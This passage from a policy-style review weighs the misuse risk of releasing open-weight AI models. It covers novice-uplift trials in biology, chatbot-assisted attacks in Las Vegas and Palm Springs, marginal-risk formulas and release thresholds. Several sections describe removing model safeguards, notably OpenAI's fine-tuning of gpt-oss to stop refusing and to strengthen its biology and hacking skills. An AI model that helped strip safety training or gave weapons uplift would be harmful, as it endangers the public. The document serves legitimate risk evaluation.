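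A model may also encourage a user's own plan, which a printed manual can't do even if it glorifies violence. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some altered models respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. He worries about the effect on people who have nobody else to talk to.

These differences don't always make the model more dangerous. A published manual may have had an editor or a knowledgeable author, whereas a model can answer any follow-up question wrongly without a novice noticing. The advantage of a conversation over a manual therefore depends on how often the model is right about users' practical problems.

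Talking to a model also changes who knows about a user's plan. A human instructor whose student describes a planned attack has the knowledge that section 842(p) requires. If a user describes the same plan to a hosted model, the company may find out from its records, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT users asked about poisons. If the user runs a released model on a private machine, nobody else finds out, including the developer. The model can't commit the offence, because the law applies to people and companies. A law that depends on knowledge could therefore leave a developer less exposed legally once it has given up its ability to notice misuse.

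### What carries over to released models

The comparison with goods gives little support to the idea that developers have no responsibility for misuse. Legislators have often put duties on suppliers of products that can do serious harm, and the duties grow with the danger. Knives are sold with few checks, buyers of arsenic once had to sign for it, and private buyers in the European Union cannot get a licence for some explosives precursors. By that standard, a small model that writes letters could be as freely available as a knife, but a model that could substantially help someone start an epidemic would call for controls at the point of supply. Nobody can control the supply once the weights are public, so the developer would have to apply any restriction before release.

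The comparison with publications, by contrast, favors fewer restrictions. Libraries lawfully hold toxicology textbooks and scientific papers on dangerous viruses, and American law lets people publish even bomb-making instructions if they have no criminal purpose. It would be strange to forbid a model to repeat a lethal dose that any pharmacist can look up. If a release adds no risk, restricting only the model burdens its honest users and leaves attackers with the same information as before.

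Governments can also control the materials, wherever the instructions came from. This works best for chemicals, which a bomb maker has to buy and then uses up. It works less well for pathogens, because anyone with a living sample can grow more. Controls on materials are therefore least able to make up for the release of a dangerous AI model when the danger is biological.

The case for treating models differently from books is that models also find the relevant facts, fit them to a person's situation and correct that person's mistakes. The history of arsenic and the Paladin ruling cannot show how much this helps someone without training. Researchers have tried to measure it by giving volunteers a task and letting only some of them use a model.

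## How much does a model help someone who wants to cause harm?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models were no more likely to finish the work than novices with only the internet. But models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems. The results differ partly because people can know what to do without being able to do it, and partly because the models gave wrong advice. Newer models make fewer of those mistakes.

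### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The results appear in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

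The tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The first was a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus, and a fifth task was measuring genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

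The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. No other task showed a clear difference.

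Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards analyzed the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these, more people succeeded with a model than without one. The models apparently helped people start and get further, but did not help more of them finish.

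### What "no significant difference" means

A difference is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance when the models have no effect. The difference between four successes and five is far from significant. But success was so rare in both groups that the same result could easily arise if the models had a moderate effect.

If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the share of finishers would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance of detection would have been 73%.

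The trial does count against a very large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about the likely results: 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted that 12% of participants would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants with models would have finished, but only four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* cautiously concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

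The combined analysis also estimates a 1.32-fold improvement for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Without models, 6.6% of people finished, so this improvement would mean about two more finishers per hundred people, but the true number could be anywhere from two fewer to nine more. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered.

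### How novices do at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved on a computer. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The models were from about the same time as those in the Active Site trial.

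Novices with the internet alone got about 5% of the answers right, and those who also had models got over 17%. The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the tests, and on three of these, novices with models did better than the experts, who had the internet but no models. The table includes two of those three:

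| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices, internet and models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing pieces of DNA | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A virology design problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The exception is the last row, where the models gave no advantage. Both groups had received the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, which was finding the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others.

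Many of the novices used the models badly. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult them scored 25.3%. Novices also had trouble recognising wrong answers. Those who used models and said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

Other studies of written work found gains of similar size. In 2025 Anthropic tested how much its models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), Claude Opus 4 improved their performance 2.53-fold, enough for the company to apply stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of uplift had samples as small as 8 to 10 people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's testing. It found that a model made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions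 for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

These gains are recent. In 2024 OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a study of attack planning with models from 2023, and neither found a statistically significant improvement.

### Whole plans are harder than questions

A plan for an attack has many parts, and one bad mistake can ruin it. The largest study of such plans found less uplift than the tests with short answers did. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most participants had taken at least one college course in a relevant science but had no degree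 in it. One group used a search engine, another used an Amazon model not yet released, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help.

Experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing how it had been produced. The researchers called a gain "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the gain fell below the standard in a repeat of the test.

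Model assistance improved biological plans the least. The experts rated the instruction that novices received as equal to or better than an expert's for 19% of the model-assisted biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. The novices evidently received some very good instruction but did not turn it into much better plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only guess at their chances of success.

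In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI reported the first of these studies to test open-weight models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people with no scientific background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten of them used Reflection's own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined total.

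Reflection AI's trial can compare the two models, but it can't establish the company's conclusion that neither gives novices material uplift, because nobody in it worked with the internet alone. The company also points out that both groups had a median score of zero, but a median is a poor measure of a danger that could come from one unusually capable user. One person scored 56, and it is impossible to tell from a single case whether that was due to the model or the person's own ability. The company's account doesn't mention removing either model's safeguards, so refusals may explain some of the zeros.

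### Knowledge and practical skill

Time may be one reason models helped more at a desk than in a laboratory. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had only hours, while each participant in the Active Site trial had up to 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks. In eight weeks, a patient person with a search engine can find much of what a model would have told them on the first day. If time does explain the difference, part of the gain in the desk study was speed, and the people with only the internet might have caught up if they had had longer. The result for the problem that came with its key paper also supports this explanation.

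Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Someone growing cells, for example, has to notice when the cells look unhealthy and handle them without contaminating them. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, the participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

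A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that tacit knowledge explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. It reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Participants began that task by choosing which of the supplied pieces to join and by what method, a decision that needed no manual skill.

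The original study counted 56 people with models as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. The 29 may have been the ablest people in the group, so others told the right materials and method might have done worse.

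Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. Better models might give wrong advice less often, but they will not make up for a user's lack of hands-on skill.

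Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that security experts rely too much on lab inexperience as protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks. The Active Site trial gives their argument some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 55% of the group without models managed it. Yet more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to finish the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and a harmless virus.

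People with money and a motive can also fail through ignorance alone. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a biological weapon in 1993 but used the wrong strain of bacterium. If a group could do everything else, a model that corrected one such error could help it more than the model's average effect on novices suggests. But the cult's liquid was also too weak, so correcting the strain might not have been enough.

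### What the trials leave out

None of these trials compared an altered open-weight model with the internet alone. Active Site came closest in one respect, because it switched off the filters on its hosted models. If released models have stayed only a few months behind hosted ones in biology, the best of them are now more capable than the models Active Site used. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, and all of them scored at least 48%, compared with about 31% for a typical expert. On an earlier version of that test, the mid-2025 models in the desk study had averaged 41%. These scores measure what the models know, but not how much of that knowledge a novice could use.

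The volunteers didn't want to hurt anyone, either. They worked alone, for an hourly wage, and stopped when the trial ended. Somebody planning an attack might work for a year, bring in friends with other skills, or learn to use models much better than the volunteers, who had four hours of training. Forty per cent of the Active Site participants who had models never gave them a picture of their work. But the participants also didn't have to raise money, obtain materials without attracting attention, build a laboratory or hide it from the neighbours. METR (2026), in an article by one of the trial's senior researchers, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of models in real life.

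There is also a gap in the evidence about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases had far more training than that. Trained people are fewer than novices, but each starts closer to success. METR calls for trials with teams of experts but expects these to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

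Results also arrive late. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. It accepts that a company may sometimes learn of a danger after release, except when nobody can reverse the release, as with every open-weight model.

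### Poisons and explosives

The laboratory results don't apply to poisons and explosives. Recreating a virus takes weeks of delicate work, whereas poisoning one person may take no laboratory skill. A model that states a lethal dose doesn't help with a poisoner's main difficulties, which are getting hold of the substance and avoiding suspicion.

Explosives fall in between. Instructions have circulated for decades, but a novice who misunderstands them may fail or die, so a model that answered the novice's questions correctly might be of real help.

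There is little controlled evidence on these subjects. Apart from the biology trials, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* was a randomised trial with 157 people, but it concerned hacking. For chemicals, the best evidence is Amazon's study. Its model did not improve the science in the novices' chemical plans, but it did help people revise the practical side, such as avoiding the police, and that improvement nearly met the researchers' standard for a material gain. Every chemical plan had to aim at a hundred casualties or more, so the study is little guide to how much a model would help someone who wants to poison a relative.

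An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, offers a good argument for this, although it mainly warns against exaggeration. It argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the AI threats people anticipate are still hypothetical. Given that history, most terrorists are unlikely to choose an engineered virus, but they might still use a free chatbot for advice on a simpler weapon.

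### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

Criminal investigations provide some evidence about people who intended harm. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, shot himself and blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven people had minor injuries. The Las Vegas police said that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, asking about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given only public information and had warned against illegal acts.

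ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time, but it seems unlikely to have done more. As a trained soldier, he needed less advice than most people, and a search engine could have answered questions of that kind. The police account contains no evidence that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT.

The second case is less clear. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to the federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives, and Park had supplied a large quantity of a chemical for making them. Park died in custody before trial. The explosion was powerful, so advice on the bomb may have mattered more than it did in Las Vegas. But Bartkus apparently also had a human helper who gave him materials, which a chatbot can't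 supply.

In both cases investigators could find out what the attacker had asked, but not what he would have done without the answers. Such cases also give a one-sided picture, because a person who gives up after a refusal, or who follows bad advice and fails in private, usually leaves nothing for the police to investigate. If an attacker had used a released model on a private computer, investigators would have to find the computer and recover the conversation from it.

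Terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke write that violent extremists have used AI to plan operations. They expect it to be most useful to scattered groups and to individuals those groups inspire. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses, and that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The two American cases fit that description, since the attackers used a chatbot as one source of information among others for a familiar kind of attack.

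The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two imagined attacks and nine predictions about how the first real one may happen. The predictions add no evidence of how much models help, but Casper and his co-authors worded them so that the first such attack could prove them wrong.

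## What would an evaluation have to show before a release could be defended?

Developers release new models faster than researchers can run trials, so each developer has to decide with incomplete evidence whether to publish weights it can never take back. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for that decision. One company can therefore do very little testing and release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

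In a sound evaluation, the developer would first name a threat and a kind of attacker. The developer would then test the model in the altered form that an attacker would use, with a search engine and other tools, and compare the help it gives with the best help already available. Some of the evidence would come from people attempting the task with the model, because users get less out of models than one would expect from test scores. The developer would set the limit of acceptable risk before seeing the results, leave a margin for later improvements, and let outsiders check the evaluation.

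### Marginal risk as a formula

Marginal risk depends on how often people attempt an attack, how much the release improves their chances, and how much harm a success does:

marginal risk = *A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Here *A* is the number of attempts over some period. *p*₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the developer releases the model, and *p*₀ is the chance if it doesn't. *H* is the average harm from a successful attempt.

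Suppose a developer wants to release a hypothetical model called Heron and worries about small groups with no trained biologist trying to start disease outbreaks. It expects 20 attempts over the next ten years and 1,000 deaths from each one that succeeds. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success if Heron stays private and a 1.2% chance if the developer releases it. The release would add 20 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 40 expected deaths over the decade.

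If two groups with trained staff each became two percentage points more likely to succeed, that would also add 40 expected deaths, but a trial with novices would not detect the increase. The developer therefore has to specify the type of attacker before choosing the tests.

A release can also change the number of attempts. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, asks in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm as well as help with the technical work. If Heron's release prompted two extra attempts, the added deaths would rise from 40 to 64, because those groups would not otherwise have tried.

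The average harm is the hardest number to estimate, because a few extreme cases can dominate it. If one successful attack in a hundred started an epidemic that killed a million people, the average would be above 10,000 deaths instead of 1,000. *Risks benefits of dual use foundation models with widely available model weights*, a report by the American government agency NTIA, calls it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits. The formula won't give a developer a reliable estimate of deaths, but it shows that testing a model mainly helps estimate *p*₁ − *p*₀ and that the other terms need other evidence.

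### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

Much of the current debate about marginal risk goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They set out six steps for anyone who argues that open-weight models make a particular kind of misuse worse:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm would exist without open-weight models.
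3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open-weight models add, given that harm and those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increased risk. The incomplete analysis also helps explain why people who had read the same research disagreed so sharply. Some had looked at what models could do and others at what the internet already offered.

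Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases. They found that open-weight image models were already adding considerable risk of fake sexual images, because users could train the models to depict a specific person, the results had hurt real people, and good defences were hard to imagine. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones as well. They also knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in such a search with an open-weight model. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the conclusion about software flaws needs new evidence, though the reasoning behind it still applies.

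The fifth step has no term of its own in the formula, but it affects the result. If companies that make DNA started checking every order, *p*₁ and *p*₀ would both fall, and the gap between them would probably shrink.

The researchers also say that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for the downsides of keeping a model private. It covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. A developer that followed all six steps would know more about the risk of a release, but would still have to decide whether to accept it.

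### Compared with what?

The value of *p*₀ depends on what the attacker would use instead, which could be a search engine, another open-weight model or a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker can get past. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because people can often trick them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness.

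If each developer compares its new model only with the last one released, though, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose Heron's developer accepts at most 50 expected deaths from a release. Heron adds 40, so it passes. A competitor then builds a slightly better model, compares it with Heron and finds that the chance of a successful attack would rise from 1.2% to 1.4%. That adds another 40 deaths, so this model passes too. After five such releases, counting Heron, the chance has reached 2%. Although each release stayed below the limit, together they have added 200 expected deaths, four times what the limit allows for one release.

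*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two possible comparisons. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, while a pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. The paper finds that AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, and Tse and colleagues, also warn that a series of small steps could add up to a large risk.

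An evaluation should report results against both the recent and the older baseline. A developer needs the recent baseline to know what its own decision will change. Once four models are out, withholding the fifth prevents only the 40 deaths that the fifth would add. The older baseline shows whether all the releases together have become too dangerous.

A fixed limit on total risk also rewards haste. Developers that publish early use up the allowance, and later developers cannot publish even if their models add no more risk than the earlier models did. Developers could agree on how to avoid this, or a government could impose a rule, but a single company that holds back while others publish will do little except lose customers.

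### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers have often estimated the danger of an open-weight model by counting how many unsafe requests it refuses. Wallace and colleagues point out that this tests only the version the developer released. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they ran a worst-case evaluation, in which testers remove a model's safeguards and strengthen its dangerous abilities through training before testing it.

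OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training systems and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. It then played this attacker, using its own best training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability.

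They rewarded the model for solving biology problems with a web browser. They took the problems from public and private collections, and wrote extra exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures because the model was furthest behind experts at this. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from competitions in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

The biology tests covered planning, unwritten laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. For one test, specialists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used that nobody could find online, and 12 experts answered the same questions for comparison. The altered model did very well on written questions but was worse than experts at finding errors in procedures.

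The researchers compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own four tests and below o3 on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without a browser.

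The hacking training achieved little. The altered model stayed below o3, and none of the models completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but the failures would probably attract attention on a live system.

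OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open-weight models but would not increase it substantially. OpenAI also asked its internal Safety Advisory Group whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the company's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The group concluded that even the altered model did not reach this level.

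### How much of the standard did the study meet?

| Requirement | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Named threat and attacker | Described the attacker's skills and budget, and the novices the model might help | Yes |
| Altered model with tools | Removed refusals, trained in both fields, added a browser or a terminal | Mostly |
| Best existing alternative | Compared with three open-weight models and o3 | Mostly |
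| Evidence from people | Used experts' scores for comparison, but ran no trial with novices | No |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | Defined "High" in words, without publishing the scores that would count | Partly |
| Margin for later improvements | Tried several ways to get more out of the model, but stated no margin | Partly |
| Outside checking | SecureBio helped run tests and METR reviewed the methods, but OpenAI made the decision | Partly |

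The comparison with o3 may understate the risk of a release. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the model. But the public could only use o3 with its safeguards on. If those safeguards stopped some attackers, releasing an equally capable model without them would increase the risk. The comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence of low marginal risk. It was a cautious comparison, because OpenAI gave extra training to its own model but not to the others.

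The study measured a determined and well-equipped attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a better method. Their training data was small, their tools were simple, and they never trained the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The filter had made little visible difference, so restoring those documents might not have helped much, but only a test could confirm this.

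The missing criteria for "High" are a bigger problem. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) notes that OpenAI followed several recommendations, including describing the attacker it assumed and showing results with only the refusals removed. But OpenAI had not published, for example, which experts' scores a model would have to beat to count as High, even though it was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored about as well as o3, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

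Özcan and colleagues criticise the comparison with existing models because the baseline shifts as new models are released, and say that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Despite its gaps, the gpt-oss study gave the public more information about the risk than these competitors did.

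### How many people would a trial need?

No volunteers worked with gpt-oss in OpenAI's study, so it couldn't show how much the model would help anyone. A trial could, if it were large enough. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

In this formula, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on how sure the researchers want to be. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for improvement and would wrongly find one in 5% of trials of a useless model. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

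In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of people without models finished the core laboratory work. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a trial would need

*n* = 6.18 × 0.176 / 0.00436 ≈ 250

people in each group. The stricter test that Hong and colleagues used would take about 280. Their trial had only about 77. They had planned for much larger numbers of successes, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been plenty for that.

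The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 500 people would cost around $6.2 million at the same rate. That is a lot for a small company, and about what Kapoor and colleagues estimate it would cost to train Meta's whole 2023 Llama 2 series on rented processors.

To defend a release, a developer should have to show that the uplift is probably below its limit. Failing to detect an effect isn't enough, because a trial that is too small will usually find nothing, and a company could pass by running a poor one. If the limit is a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% and the model has no effect, about 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below the limit. If the model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.32, the best estimate for the core tasks in the Active Site trial, the number rises to about 430. Under this rule a small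 trial makes a release harder to defend, so the developer has a reason to pay for a good one.

Even a very large trial would not be enough to detect a release's effect on the success of real attacks. In the invented example, Heron's release raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.2%, and a trial would need about 34,000 people per group to detect that increase. Researchers therefore have to study separate steps on which more people succeed. If 20% of people succeed at a step without the model, about 60 people per group are enough to detect a doubling to 40%.

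However, an uplift that looks modest when each step is tested separately could matter a great deal over a whole project. If a model made success 1.3 times as likely on each of five independent steps, it would make finishing all five 3.7 times as likely. Real steps aren't independent, since someone who is good at one is often good at the next, so the true figure would probably be smaller.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case. Their volunteers used ordinary hosted models that had no special training or software for laboratory work. A developer could combine the two kinds of evidence by giving volunteers its altered, specially trained model. The trial would need a secure site because it would involve the most dangerous version of the model.

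### Thresholds for models that nobody can take back

A developer should decide before testing what results would rule out a release. By the time the results arrive, it will have paid for the training and perhaps announced a date, so it will want to release the model, and almost any score can look acceptable when compared with some other model's. Setting the limit in advance also lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to it.

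In 2026 the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which adapts such limits to open-weight models. It considers four things together: where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outpace society's ability to withstand the harm.

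Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer gives up control over who uses or alters it. They judge the model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

They don't say how much lower the threshold should be, but we can roughly estimate it with the marginal-risk formula. Suppose a hosted model's filters and bans would stop nine out of ten people who try to misuse it. If a developer published an equally capable model, ten times as many people could misuse it. To keep the risk the same, the released model could give each of them only a tenth as much uplift. If the hosted model's safeguards stopped only half, the released model could give half as much. So how cautious a developer should be about releasing weights depends partly on how well hosted models' safeguards work.

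The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that other people have altered. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way to hear about problems.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or approved users, or host it while deciding about the weights.
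- **Red:** The model has crossed a limit for an unacceptable danger, such as help with biological weapons. The developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

For a hosted model in the yellow zone, a company can check its customers and filter their requests. These measures stop working once the weights are public, so in practice only a green model qualifies for unrestricted release. If a released model later turns out to be red, the remaining defences have to come from people outside the company.

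The test for the green zone is a good one, because a developer can't pass it by pointing to refusals. But Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four factors and give no scores or formula for combining them, so two companies could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Under the green-zone test, that need not count against the release, since anyone could have removed the model's refusals, but the case for releasing such a model then has to rest on how little help it gives.

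### Room for later improvements

What people can do with a released model changes even though its weights stay the same, because they may get better search tools, better training data or software that lets several models work together. In the gpt-oss study, much of the altered model's gain in biology came from the browser and the removal of refusals, which gives some idea of the effect. A model just below the limit on release day could be above it a year later.

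Nobody has established how large the margin should be. A developer could estimate it by taking a model it released a year or two ago and testing it with today's tools and training methods. If the old model now scores ten points higher than it did at release, the new one should have to score at least ten points below the limit. Hosted models can also serve as an early warning, as NTIA suggests, because open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities within months or years.

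Society's defences may improve during the same period. Tse and colleagues allow for this, and note that open-weight models can help by giving defenders tools they can adapt. But a developer should be careful about counting on such improvements, because it can't undo the release if they don't happen. It should also repeat the affected tests if it changes the model's training or tools before launch, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

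### Who checks the results

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, does the training and interprets the scores. It may not try very hard to make the model dangerous, and an outsider who sees only the results can't tell how hard it tried. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access to the weights before release, so they can alter the model themselves.

Few developers come close to this standard. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found all four for only one family, and none for most.

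Anyone can test a model after its release. Guerra's team at RAND did so and found that several open-weight models were about as capable as the leading hosted ones, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Such tests can inform decisions about future releases, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the models tested. Governments could insist on access before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which no later review can correct.

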